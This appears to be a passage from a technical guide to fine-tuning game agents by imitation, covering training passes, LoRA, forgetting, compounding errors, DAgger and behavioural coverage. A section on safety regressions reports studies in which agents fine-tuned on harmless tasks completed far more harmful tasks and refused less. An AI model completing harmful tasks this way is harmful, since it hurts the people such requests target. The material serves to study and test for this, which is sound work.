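In the Baseten runs with 5,000 examples, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose. An automated judge's scores for the task itself stayed level or improved through eight passes, even as the loss rose. In about half the cases, though, the model got worse at following general instructions. One model's score on a standard instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. For the same amount of training, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the held-out loss by 16% on average.

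The developers had refined these datasets until each example passed the same judge that later scored the models, so the steady task scores may be less reassuring than they look.

The two-pass rule does not carry over directly to game agents, which can need far more passes. The 300 Bleeding Edge trajectories contain about 30,000 moments. If each of the 128 items in a batch was a full 32-step window, 1,500 batches would have used each moment about 200 times. The very low learning rate probably made this much repetition tolerable.

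Repetition may also cause problems in later training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that models trained on repeated solutions to reasoning problems became fragile when training continued on something else. Preference training usually comes next, so a policy that looks fine after fine-tuning may still lose skills at that stage.

### Context length and image augmentation

A longer context gives the policy more information about things that are no longer on screen, but takes more computing. The Bleeding Edge policy used 32 images because the player controls the camera and sees only part of the island at a time. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from more than one past image, probably because the screen already showed enough to choose an action in their games. Because players tend to keep doing what they were doing, a policy with a long context can also predict most actions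 from recent movement and learn too little about obstacles ahead.

Image augmentation randomly alters the training images so that the policy relies less on their exact appearance. NitroGen varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, rotated images by up to five degrees and cropped them. An alteration is safe only if the recorded action is still correct afterwards. For example, mirroring an image requires swapping left and right in the recorded joystick action, and changing the hue could make a teammate look like an opponent.

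Settings from pre-training can also fail in a short fine-tuning run. NitroGen acts using a running average of its weights, which keeps 99.99% of the old average at each update. After 1,500 updates, the starting weights would still make up 86% of such an average, so the policy would seem to have learned very little.

### All the weights, the last layers or LoRA

Updating all the weights gives the policy the most freedom to learn from the demonstrations, but also makes it easiest to lose what the model learned in pre-training. Training only the last layers leaves the earlier layers unchanged, but limits the policy to the features they already compute.

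Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices A and B, and α scales their effect. The Bleeding Edge transformer has a width of 1,024, and a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about a million weights. With a rank of 64, A and B together have about 131,000. This saves memory and lets a designer keep one base policy with a small adapter for each style of play.

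In the Baseten runs, updating all the weights gave an equal or lower loss than LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A rank of 64 was enough, since doubling it added almost nothing. LoRA's best learning rate was 0.001, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so anyone who switches methods has to change the rate too. At three times LoRA's best rate, some runs became unstable, starting with the larger models.

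An untuned learning rate can make LoRA look worse than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a test on classifying unsafe prompts, in which full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6% at learning rates chosen in advance. LoRA's score was 3.4 points lower than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning's was 0.2 points lower. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly found that ten versions of LoRA reached about the same peak performance once each had a suitable rate.

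### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities while a model learns something new. The behaviour-cloning loss has no term for abilities that the demonstrations do not use, so training can destroy them without penalty. In Bleeding Edge, one such ability was turning round after hitting a wall. Freezing the original weights does not solve the problem. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports very significant forgetting with standard LoRA, which freezes those weights.

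The simplest way to reduce forgetting is to take smaller steps. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the forgetting from one update is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. If one batch has four times the loss of another, halving the learning rate for that batch keeps the limit the same. The paper's method therefore lowers the rate on high-loss batches, and it reduced forgetting by 93% on average without hurting task performance.

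Small training steps do not always prevent a model from losing older skills. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on bar exam questions, the best trade-off they found with ordinary fine-tuning was a gain of 23.3 points on the exam and a loss of 9.9 points on older skills. Another method, which trains the model on its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the demonstration, gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4.

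Another remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training data into the fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can even help with the new task. For small models learning to follow instructions, it helped as much as having 1.87 times as much instruction data. It helped most when pre-training had included little data like the new task. If a quarter of the training is replay, the run takes a third longer. Developers without the original data can use similar public data or generate some with the model before fine-tuning it. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of original and generated data.

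Replay is harder to use when the aim is to remove habits the model learned in pre-training. Replaying unfiltered recordings from the start of a Bleeding Edge match would bring back the wandering that the demonstrations were meant to replace. A designer could replay fights and other parts of the match where the base policy's behaviour is acceptable.

A third approach penalises the policy for moving away from the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's choices. This divergence is about 0.19 for the update at the crossroads. Jiang and colleagues multiply it by β to set the strength of the penalty. The update lowered the loss by 0.76, so β would have to be about 4 for the penalty to cancel the gain.

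A penalty measured only on the demonstrations does little to protect behaviour elsewhere, so it is worth combining with replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested this combination. With a weak penalty, the models learned the new task as well as before and forgot less than a seventh as much.

### What changes inside the model

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared a billion-parameter Gemma model's activations before and after fine-tuning on four separate tasks. The activations hardly changed direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each meant to represent something recognisable, such as computer code or a polite greeting. The similarity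 between the features before and after fine-tuning fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. Some of the affected features had no obvious connection with the task, such as code features after training on arithmetic.

This suggests that a small overall change can hide larger changes in particular features, but the evidence is limited. A feature switches on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can switch many features on or off. The study does not compare fine-tuning with random shifts of the same size, and its breakdown by type is based on only 10 to 50 features per task and layer.

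### Weighting the loss by the base model's probabilities

Ordinary fine-tuning can make the largest updates on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Jiang and colleagues explain why by rewriting it as reinforcement learning in which only the demonstrated response earns a reward, equal to one divided by its probability. A response with a probability of 1% then earns 50 times the reward of one with a probability of 50%. An earlier method, DFT, counters this by multiplying each token's loss by the current model's probability for it. But tokens that start out likely then receive more weight, so training makes them more likely and increases their weight further.

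*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) takes the token weights from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. PriFT-prob uses the copy's probability for the demonstrated token as the weight. PriFT-mass adds up the copy's probabilities for all tokens no more likely than the demonstrated one, and trains on the demonstrated token only if the total is at least 0.5. Computing the weights takes one extra run through the data, which adds about 17% to the compute for two training passes.

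The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on five sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

The advantage partly lasted through later reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 47.7% accuracy when it started from PriFT-mass, compared with 42.7% when it started from ordinary fine-tuning, but it solved slightly fewer problems in at least one attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning had made this model worse, so gentler fine-tuning settings might have narrowed the gap.

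PriFT could be a bad choice for teaching a behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. At the crossroads, turning left has a probability of 0.25 and wandering 0.15. These add up to 0.40, so PriFT-mass would skip every demonstration of the left turn the designer wants. Wang and colleagues tested only language models and left tasks with weak support in the base model to future work.

### Reading the training curves

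It helps to plot the loss on training and held-out demonstrations, with separate curves for buttons and joysticks. These curves can reveal many faults, but they don't show whether the model has forgotten older skills. Joshi and colleagues found no clear difference in training loss, or in how far the weights had moved, between runs with and without severe forgetting. Their only reliable check was to test older skills directly, and three well-chosen tests led them to the same settings as the full set of nine.

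| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loss starts near the level of random guessing | Recordings and policy encode actions differently | Replay a recording in the game through the policy's controls |
| Loss is close to zero almost at once | The answer is visible in the input, such as a gamepad display on screen | Mask it |
| Loss jumps, or ends well above its lowest point | Learning rate too high, or kept high for too long | Lower the rate and reduce it gradually during training |
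| Both losses barely fall | Learning rate too low, especially after switching to LoRA | Raise the rate |
| Training loss falls while held-out loss rises | Too many passes over too few examples | Add new demonstrations, and check task success before stopping earlier |
| Button loss falls but joystick loss stays high | Players used different sensitivities, or chose different routes | Check the settings, then compare the routes |
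| Both losses are low but the agent stands still | Idle moments dominate the data | Remove long pauses |
| Both losses look normal but older skills disappear | Forgetting | Lower the rate, add replay or penalise distance from the base policy |

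## Testing the fine-tuned policy before preferences are collected

A fine-tuned policy can predict held-out demonstrations very well and still play badly. When it is tested on a recording, it only has to predict the next action from a situation that a competent player reached. In live play, the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, and they can lead to situations that no demonstrator reached. Held-out loss doesn't measure how the policy acts in those situations.

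A policy that predicts held-out driving more accurately can still drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) discusses an experiment in which two networks with the same architecture learned to drive in Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images. Only one of them also received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When it drove, however, it covered about half the other network's distance and needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3.

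Only rollouts can show whether the policy is ready to produce runs for people to compare, though loss still helps find faults in training.

### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations the demonstrators encountered, and a run lasts 100 steps, like the ten-second crossing in Bleeding Edge. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would take one wrong step per run on average. Now suppose instead that a single mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations never show, and every later step is wrong. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is close to εt when εt is small. Summing this approximation over T steps gives about εT²/2 wrong steps.

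| Steps in the run | Wrong steps if the policy recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |

Lengthening a run from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. The increase slows in longer runs, since a run of 100 steps cannot contain more than 100 wrong ones.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general form of this argument. If each step costs between 0 and 1, imitation can add a cost of up to T²ε, and on some tasks the added cost does grow with T². In a milder case the paper cites, a second mistake can cancel the first, but the same settings still give about 29 mistakes instead of one.

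They also prove a more favourable limit of uTε, where u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert (whoever supplies the right actions) takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert never needs more than five steps to get back on course, the limit in this example is 5 × 100 × 0.01, or five wasted steps. However, ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, which held-out demonstrations do not measure.

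### When the squared growth disappears

The older argument starts from a fixed error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start instead from the number of complete demonstrations, n, and consider how likely the policy is to depart from the expert at any point in a run. Until the first departure, both are in the same situations, so it makes no difference whose run one follows. A departure can cost at most R, the full reward for a run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall compared with a consistent expert is at most

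8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose between. The length of the run does not appear. Suppose that reaching a jumppad earns 1 and failing earns 0, that there are a million possible policies, and that δ is 5%. Then 300 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 47 percentage points of the expert's, and 3,000 guarantee one within 4.7. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so the numbers are only illustrative. The useful result is that longer runs do not by themselves require more demonstrations.

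This depends on several conditions.

| Condition | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Training minimises the log loss, as behaviour cloning usually does now | Counting wrong actions instead gives a guarantee that worsens with the length of the run |
| The network is able to represent the expert's policy | The error that remains can grow with the length of the run |
| The policy uses the same weights at every step | The shortfall can grow with length again |
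| The total reward for a run has a fixed limit | If every step earns a reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to length |
| The expert always acts the same way in the same situation | More demonstrations help more slowly, and if every step earns a reward, the number needed can grow with the square of the length |

A transformer trained by behaviour cloning normally meets the conditions on loss and weights, but the conditions on the expert are harder to meet with human players. Different players take different routes. A player may also act on a sound or on an opponent seen ten seconds ago, while the Bleeding Edge policy receives only about three seconds of small images.

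Foster and colleagues' own experiments fit the theory. Each expert was a neural network, and its learner had the same architecture. Longer runs did not increase the shortfall in a walking simulation or the Atari game Beamrider, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute that increase to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as exact joystick positions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that seem easy to control. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. As remedies, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes predicting several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory demonstrations.

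Language-model agents drift away from their experts in practice. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two smaller models trained on its demonstrations of fixing software bugs. The gap between Claude's histories of actions and results and those of the smaller models shrank slightly until about turn 10, grew sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. The smaller models were therefore acting in situations their training data covered less and less well, although their histories were not necessarily worse.

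More training on the same demonstrations can make a model's choices diverge further from its expert's in situations the model itself has reached. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) measured this divergence for a 4-billion-parameter model in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. It fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in fine-tuning, then rose to about 0.126.

### Failures that the loss can hide

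Differences between recorded and live play are worth checking first because they are often easy to fix. In Bleeding Edge, for example, live runs began with no earlier images. A designer can load a few seconds of recorded images into the policy's context and let it continue playing from the matching position. If the policy then succeeds far more often, the problem is how the live runs start.

Causal confusion is harder to spot. It occurs when a policy learns to rely on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. In the standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and a policy whose input includes the light may learn to brake only when the light is already on. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to find a coffee cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it in training.

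To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added a small number to the screen in several Atari games to show the player's previous action. Policies trained with the number predicted the player's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to play as well as policies trained without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy trained with the number scored lower than the one trained without it, even though its held-out loss was also lower.

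A direct test is to change only the suspected cue. If removing the bowl changes where the robot reaches, the robot was using the bowl. The simplest repair is to hide the cue. When nobody knows which cue is responsible, de Haan and colleagues train one policy with random parts of its input hidden, then run it with different parts hidden and keep the version that earns the most reward. They can also ask an expert about the situations where the versions disagree most. OREO randomly hides whole objects during training, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked.

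Preference training may not fix causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models learned misleading cues even from many comparisons. One of the Bleeding Edge reward models seems to have learned a similar cue, as it favoured runs from a particular spawn point.

Idling can come from the same kind of shortcut. Suppose a player holds each input for 20 steps on average. A policy that always repeats the last action is right 95% of the time, but it never starts, stops or turns. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. One can detect it by measuring accuracy only at the steps where the player changed an input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related failure in which a driving policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped.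 It also notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one of these problems works on another.

An agent that gets stuck after a mistake is usually easy to spot, as it was at the wall in Bleeding Edge. Language-model agents can get stuck rereading the same file. Lauffer and colleagues catch most such loops with two rules that flag a run if the agent takes an identical action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. In a game, a similar rule could flag an agent that pushes forward for three seconds without moving.

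### DAgger and human takeover

When the policy fails in situations the demonstrations don't cover, the most direct fix is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which an expert labels the situations the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues, who introduced it, add each round's labels to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole set, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds of DAgger, the expert can control some of the actions so that a weak policy does not spend every run in states it cannot recover from. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the performance gap between the policy and the expert grows with the task length T instead of T², provided the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. Foster and colleagues find that DAgger has no general advantage over ordinary imitation under the conditions of their theory, but they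 expect interaction with an expert to help on some real problems.

Li and colleagues found that DAgger worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for software agents. At each turn, they chose at random whether the expert model or the learner would act, with the expert acting more often at the start. The expert labelled every turn, including those where the learner acted. On 466 real software problems, a 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 27.3% with DAgger, compared with 22.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29.8% and 23.4%. The margin of error on each score is about four percentage points, so the evidence is stronger for the larger model.

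A model can easily label thousands of situations, but a person would struggle to give the right gamepad state ten times a second for a character someone else is controlling. Taking over and playing to the end is easier. Lauffer and colleagues tested this with an expert model in place of a person. The learner began each task, the expert took over at a random point in the first 30 turns, and the researchers kept only runs that passed the software's tests. They trained the learner only on the expert's part of those runs.

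| Training data for a 32-billion-parameter model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Takeovers, with the learner's own actions included in training | 31.8% |
| Takeovers, without filtering out loops | 36.4% |

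Takeovers beat full demonstrations by only a few points on a 500-problem test, so the advantage could partly be luck. The fall to 31.8% is more convincing, and it supports training only on the expert's actions. The looping runs did surprising damage given that the filter removed less than 4% of the runs. Some of them had passed the tests, so filtering for success alone was not enough.

For a game, it probably makes sense to take over at random moments as well as when the agent is obviously stuck. Otherwise the new data will show how to get away from a wall but not how to avoid reaching it.

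### Safety regressions after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that an earlier stage of training deliberately added. Many developers start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of ordinary tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested how this affects refusals. They fine-tuned three open models to navigate websites, and the same three plus two commercial models to complete tasks by writing code. The training data contained no harmful tasks. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

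| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| Web: GLM-4 9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Web: Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Code: Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| Code: GLM-4 9B | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
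| Code: Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| Code: GPT-4o mini | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Code: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

All the models completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but some of the increase probably reflects greater skill. Qwen refused slightly more web tasks but completed four times as many harmful ones, most likely because it had learned to use websites. Llama's success rate on harmless coding tasks stayed the same while its completion rate on harmful ones rose by 23 percentage points, so greater skill does not explain that increase.

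Refusals fell for all five models on coding tasks, but only for Llama on web tasks. The web test had 63 harmful tasks, so a few changed answers can change the refusal rate by several points. Hahm and colleagues report a rate of 7.9% for the fine-tuned Llama web agent in one table and 0% in another.

A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes how the model starts its responses. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Demonstrations of harmless tasks begin with an action, so imitating them makes the model more likely to begin with an action whatever the request. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) finds that harmless examples weaken safety when they teach a large enough shift from refusing to complying and the model cannot tie that shift to a narrow surface feature.

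Fine-tuning on data unrelated to agents can also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two chat models, and that preserving the internal features involved in refusal prevented much of the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that weaken safety can pass filters designed to catch harmful ones, so screening the data is not enough.

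However, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' safety training could survive later training for helpfulness, although the researchers had expected it to be undone. They used preference training for both stages, so the result may not apply to supervised fine-tuning. Still, it makes testing each model more sensible than assuming that its refusals have gone.

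Hahm and colleagues also tried to restore refusals without retraining. Starting every response with "I can't" made the Llama web agent refuse all the harmful tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their better method, PING, has a language model propose 100 opening phrases and keeps the one with the best combined score for refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. It raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points. The Llama coding agent still refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks with PING, and 39.1% when they added a separate model to screen requests. PING leaves the weights unchanged, so later training would start from the same weakened policy.

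Fine-tuning on refusals can do more harm than good. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%.

### A test protocol

The tests should start equally often from every position the agent will face in use, which for Bleeding Edge means all four spawn points. A smaller, separate set should start in awkward places, to measure how well the agent recovers. The policy should choose actions with the same randomness it will use to produce rollouts for comparison. It also helps to allow two or three times as long as a good player needs, so that slow runs are not counted as stuck.

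For a success rate p measured over n independent runs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If something never happens in n runs, its true rate is probably below 3/n.

| Runs | Margin if half succeed | Margin if 90% succeed | Highest likely rate of something never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±8 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points | 3% |
| 250 | ±6 points | ±4 points | 1.2% |
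| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points | 0.3% |

Jelley and colleagues used 1,000 runs, so their 89% success rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. With 250 runs from each spawn point, a designer can also tabulate outcomes by starting point. Such a table would have revealed the gap in routes to the right jumppad before a day of reinforcement learning. If a desired outcome never occurs in 250 runs from some position, it is better to add demonstrations or takeovers there before collecting preferences.

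Tests of the fine-tuned policy need to count submitted solutions and solved problems separately. In Li and colleagues' study, fine-tuning mostly taught the 4-billion-parameter model to submit an answer. The share of runs with a submission rose from 52.1% to 97.6%, but the model solved only 22.9% of the problems.

A policy that fails 11% of the time will produce about 110 failures in 1,000 runs, few enough for one person to watch. Useful categories for sorting them are never moving, taking a wrong route, getting stuck after a mistake, repeating an action, and running out of time while still making progress. For language-model agents, another model can do the sorting, though a person should still check a sample. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5, following a procedure whose labels had matched human labels 87% of the time in earlier work.

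Agents that take instructions also need refusal checks, both before and after fine-tuning. These should be run with the tools the agent will have, because a model that refuses in conversation may comply when it can act. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that giving models tools raised their average rate of failing to refuse from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary ones. Running the same requests with and without tools reveals this difference. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this paired design and warns that many audits count blocked or failed harmful actions as harmless. A harmful attempt should count as a failure to refuse even if the agent lacked the skill to complete it, since later training may make it more capable.

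The checks should include similar harmless requests, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the score on harmless tasks and one minus the score on harmful ones. An agent that scores 0.8 on harmless tasks and 0.3 on harmful ones gets 0.75, while one that refuses everything gets zero. With only 63 harmful requests, the margin of error can reach 12 percentage points, so detecting a small drop in the refusal rate will take several hundred.

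## Keeping enough variety in behaviour for later training

A fine-tuned policy can have a high success rate and still be a poor starting point for preference training. Suppose one policy reaches a jumppad in 80% of runs, spread over three routes, and a second reaches one in 95% of runs, nearly always by the middle route. The second policy is the better agent if training stops there. But if the designer wants the agent to use the right-hand jumppad, the second policy will hardly ever produce a run that goes there, which is the problem that held back the Bleeding Edge agent.

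Fine-tuning makes the demonstrated behaviour more frequent by making all other behaviour less likely. This reduces useless behaviour, such as wandering and idling, but may also reduce behaviour that later training needs. Coverage is the extent to which the policy still produces this needed behaviour often enough for later training to use it.

### Measuring coverage against the demonstrator

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, define demonstrator action coverage. A policy π has it with parameter γ if, for every situation s and every action a,

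π(a | s) ≥ γ × π_demo(a | s)

where π_demo is the demonstrator's own policy. Suppose a player takes a side door on 10% of visits to a room, and the fine-tuned policy has γ = 0.05. The policy is then sure to take the door on at least 0.5% of visits. The player uses it about once in 10 visits, while the policy may need 200, which is 1/γ = 20 times as many. If a route depends on three such actions in a row, the factor can reach 20³, or 8,000.

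This standard is strict because neglecting a single action in any state makes γ small. Meeting it does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will succeed, but in some cases a policy that fails to meet it cannot even match the demonstrator, however long it is trained.

### How cloning can lose an action

Imitation from few demonstrations can fail the standard completely. If a player takes a shortcut in 3% of games, there is a 54% chance that none of 20 recordings will include it. In that case, a policy that copies the observed frequencies gives the shortcut zero probability, so γ is also zero. With 100 recordings, the chance of missing the shortcut falls to 5%.

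Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a cloned policy can leave out actions that later training needs. They construct two environments and a demonstrator for which, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that every policy limited to the cloned policy's actions falls more than ε short of the demonstrator. Further training on the policy's own rollouts does not fix this, because rollouts that never try the missing action provide no information about its value.

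The shortfall against the demonstrator is guaranteed to be small. With 300 demonstrations, ε is about 0.0002. The shortfall against the best possible policy can be much larger, because the best action may be one the demonstrator rarely takes. In the worse of the two environments, this second shortfall averages at least 0.5, and a single step can earn at most 1.

The proof applies to a policy that keeps a separate table of counts for each situation. A neural network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and it seldom gives any button a probability of exactly zero. A pre-trained network may also have learned the shortcut from other players. The proof therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

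Adding random actions everywhere can restore variety, but the better the cloned policy is, the fewer random actions the designer can add before its performance suffers. To keep the usual performance guarantee, the designer has to reduce the noise as the number of demonstrations grows, which again makes missing actions harder to find.

### Posterior behavioural cloning

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead widen the policy only where demonstrations are scarce. Their method, posterior behavioural cloning, averages over all the demonstrator policies that could plausibly have produced the recordings. When the number of actions A is finite and every demonstrator policy is equally likely beforehand, this gives

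π_post(a | s) = (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A)

where n(s) counts the visits to a situation and n(s, a) counts how often the demonstrator took action a there. The table applies the formula to two junctions at which every recorded player went straight on.

| Recorded visits | Method | Straight on | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Ordinary cloning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | Posterior | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
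| 3 | Ordinary cloning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Posterior | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

When only three players have reached a quiet junction and all went straight on, the posterior still gives turning some probability, because three players are weak evidence that nobody turns there. It gives turning very little probability once 300 players have gone straight on. The extra variety reduces performance only slightly, because the cloned policy had little data about what players do at the quiet junction.

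In the theory, the final policy is mostly the ordinary clone, mixed with a small share of the posterior. For runs of 100 steps and three actions, the share is 1%, so the left turn at the quiet junction gets a probability of about 0.17%. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee and gives a γ of roughly 1/(A + H), where H is the number of steps in a run. No method with the same guarantee can achieve a γ much higher than 1/A.

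Robot arms move continuously, so they have no discrete actions to count. Wagenmaker and colleagues train an ensemble of simple predictors, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations, and measure how much they disagree in each situation. They then train the policy as usual but add noise to each demonstrated action in proportion to the disagreement. Of the ensemble sizes they tested, about 100 worked best.

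To test the result, they used Best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates several actions at each step and a value function picks one. They trained the value function on 2,000 practice rollouts marked as successes or failures. The table shows success rates in simulation.

| Task | Clone before practice | Posterior before practice | Clone after | Clone with equal noise everywhere, after | Posterior after |
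|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% | 69.7% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square | 17.9% | 18.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

The policies were almost equally good before practice, so success rates alone would not have shown the difference. Even uniform noise helped on most tasks, though concentrating the noise where data were scarce helped more. The posterior version also reached 75% success on Square with about half as many samples when trained with a method that changes the policy's weights, which is closer to the reinforcement learning in Bleeding Edge.

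The researchers trained both kinds of policy for a real robot arm on ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. After 100 practice rollouts per task, the posterior policy succeeded in 29 of 40 trials over two tasks and the ordinary clone in 15. Before practice, the posterior policy had 11 successes and the clone had 5, so better practice explains only part of the gap.

In another experiment, on Lift, the researchers used one policy to collect the practice data and another to propose actions afterwards. The posterior policy scored 82.7% with practice data from the ordinary clone, about the same as with its own data, while the clone scored only 29.4% with data from the posterior policy. The advantage on this task therefore came from having better actions to choose between at the end, and more varied practice data did not help by itself. For a designer who wants varied runs for people to compare,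 the Best-of-N results are less encouraging than the main table suggests.

### Coverage of whole responses

For language models, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure coverage over complete responses:

Cov_N = the probability that π_data(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from the data distribution. The coverage profile is the share of responses that the model produces at least N times less often than the data do, so lower is better. If a response appears 10% of the time in the data and the model produces it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 100, so the response counts as missed when N is 50 but covered when N is 200. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling to work well.

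Their results are more favourable to imitation than the robot theory is. They show that ordinary next-token training tends to improve coverage, and that the guarantee need not worsen as responses get longer. The two accounts are compatible because they treat rare actions differently. If a policy never takes an action that the demonstrator takes 1% of the time, γ is zero, but Cov_N can be as low as 1%. Averaging is reasonable if any good answer will do, but γ, the stricter measure, is more relevant for a designer who wants one uncommon route.

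Coverage can also get worse while the model's fit to the data improves. Chen, Huang and colleagues saw this when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The checkpoint that fit the data best was not the best one for repeated sampling.

### When the highest score is a poor guide

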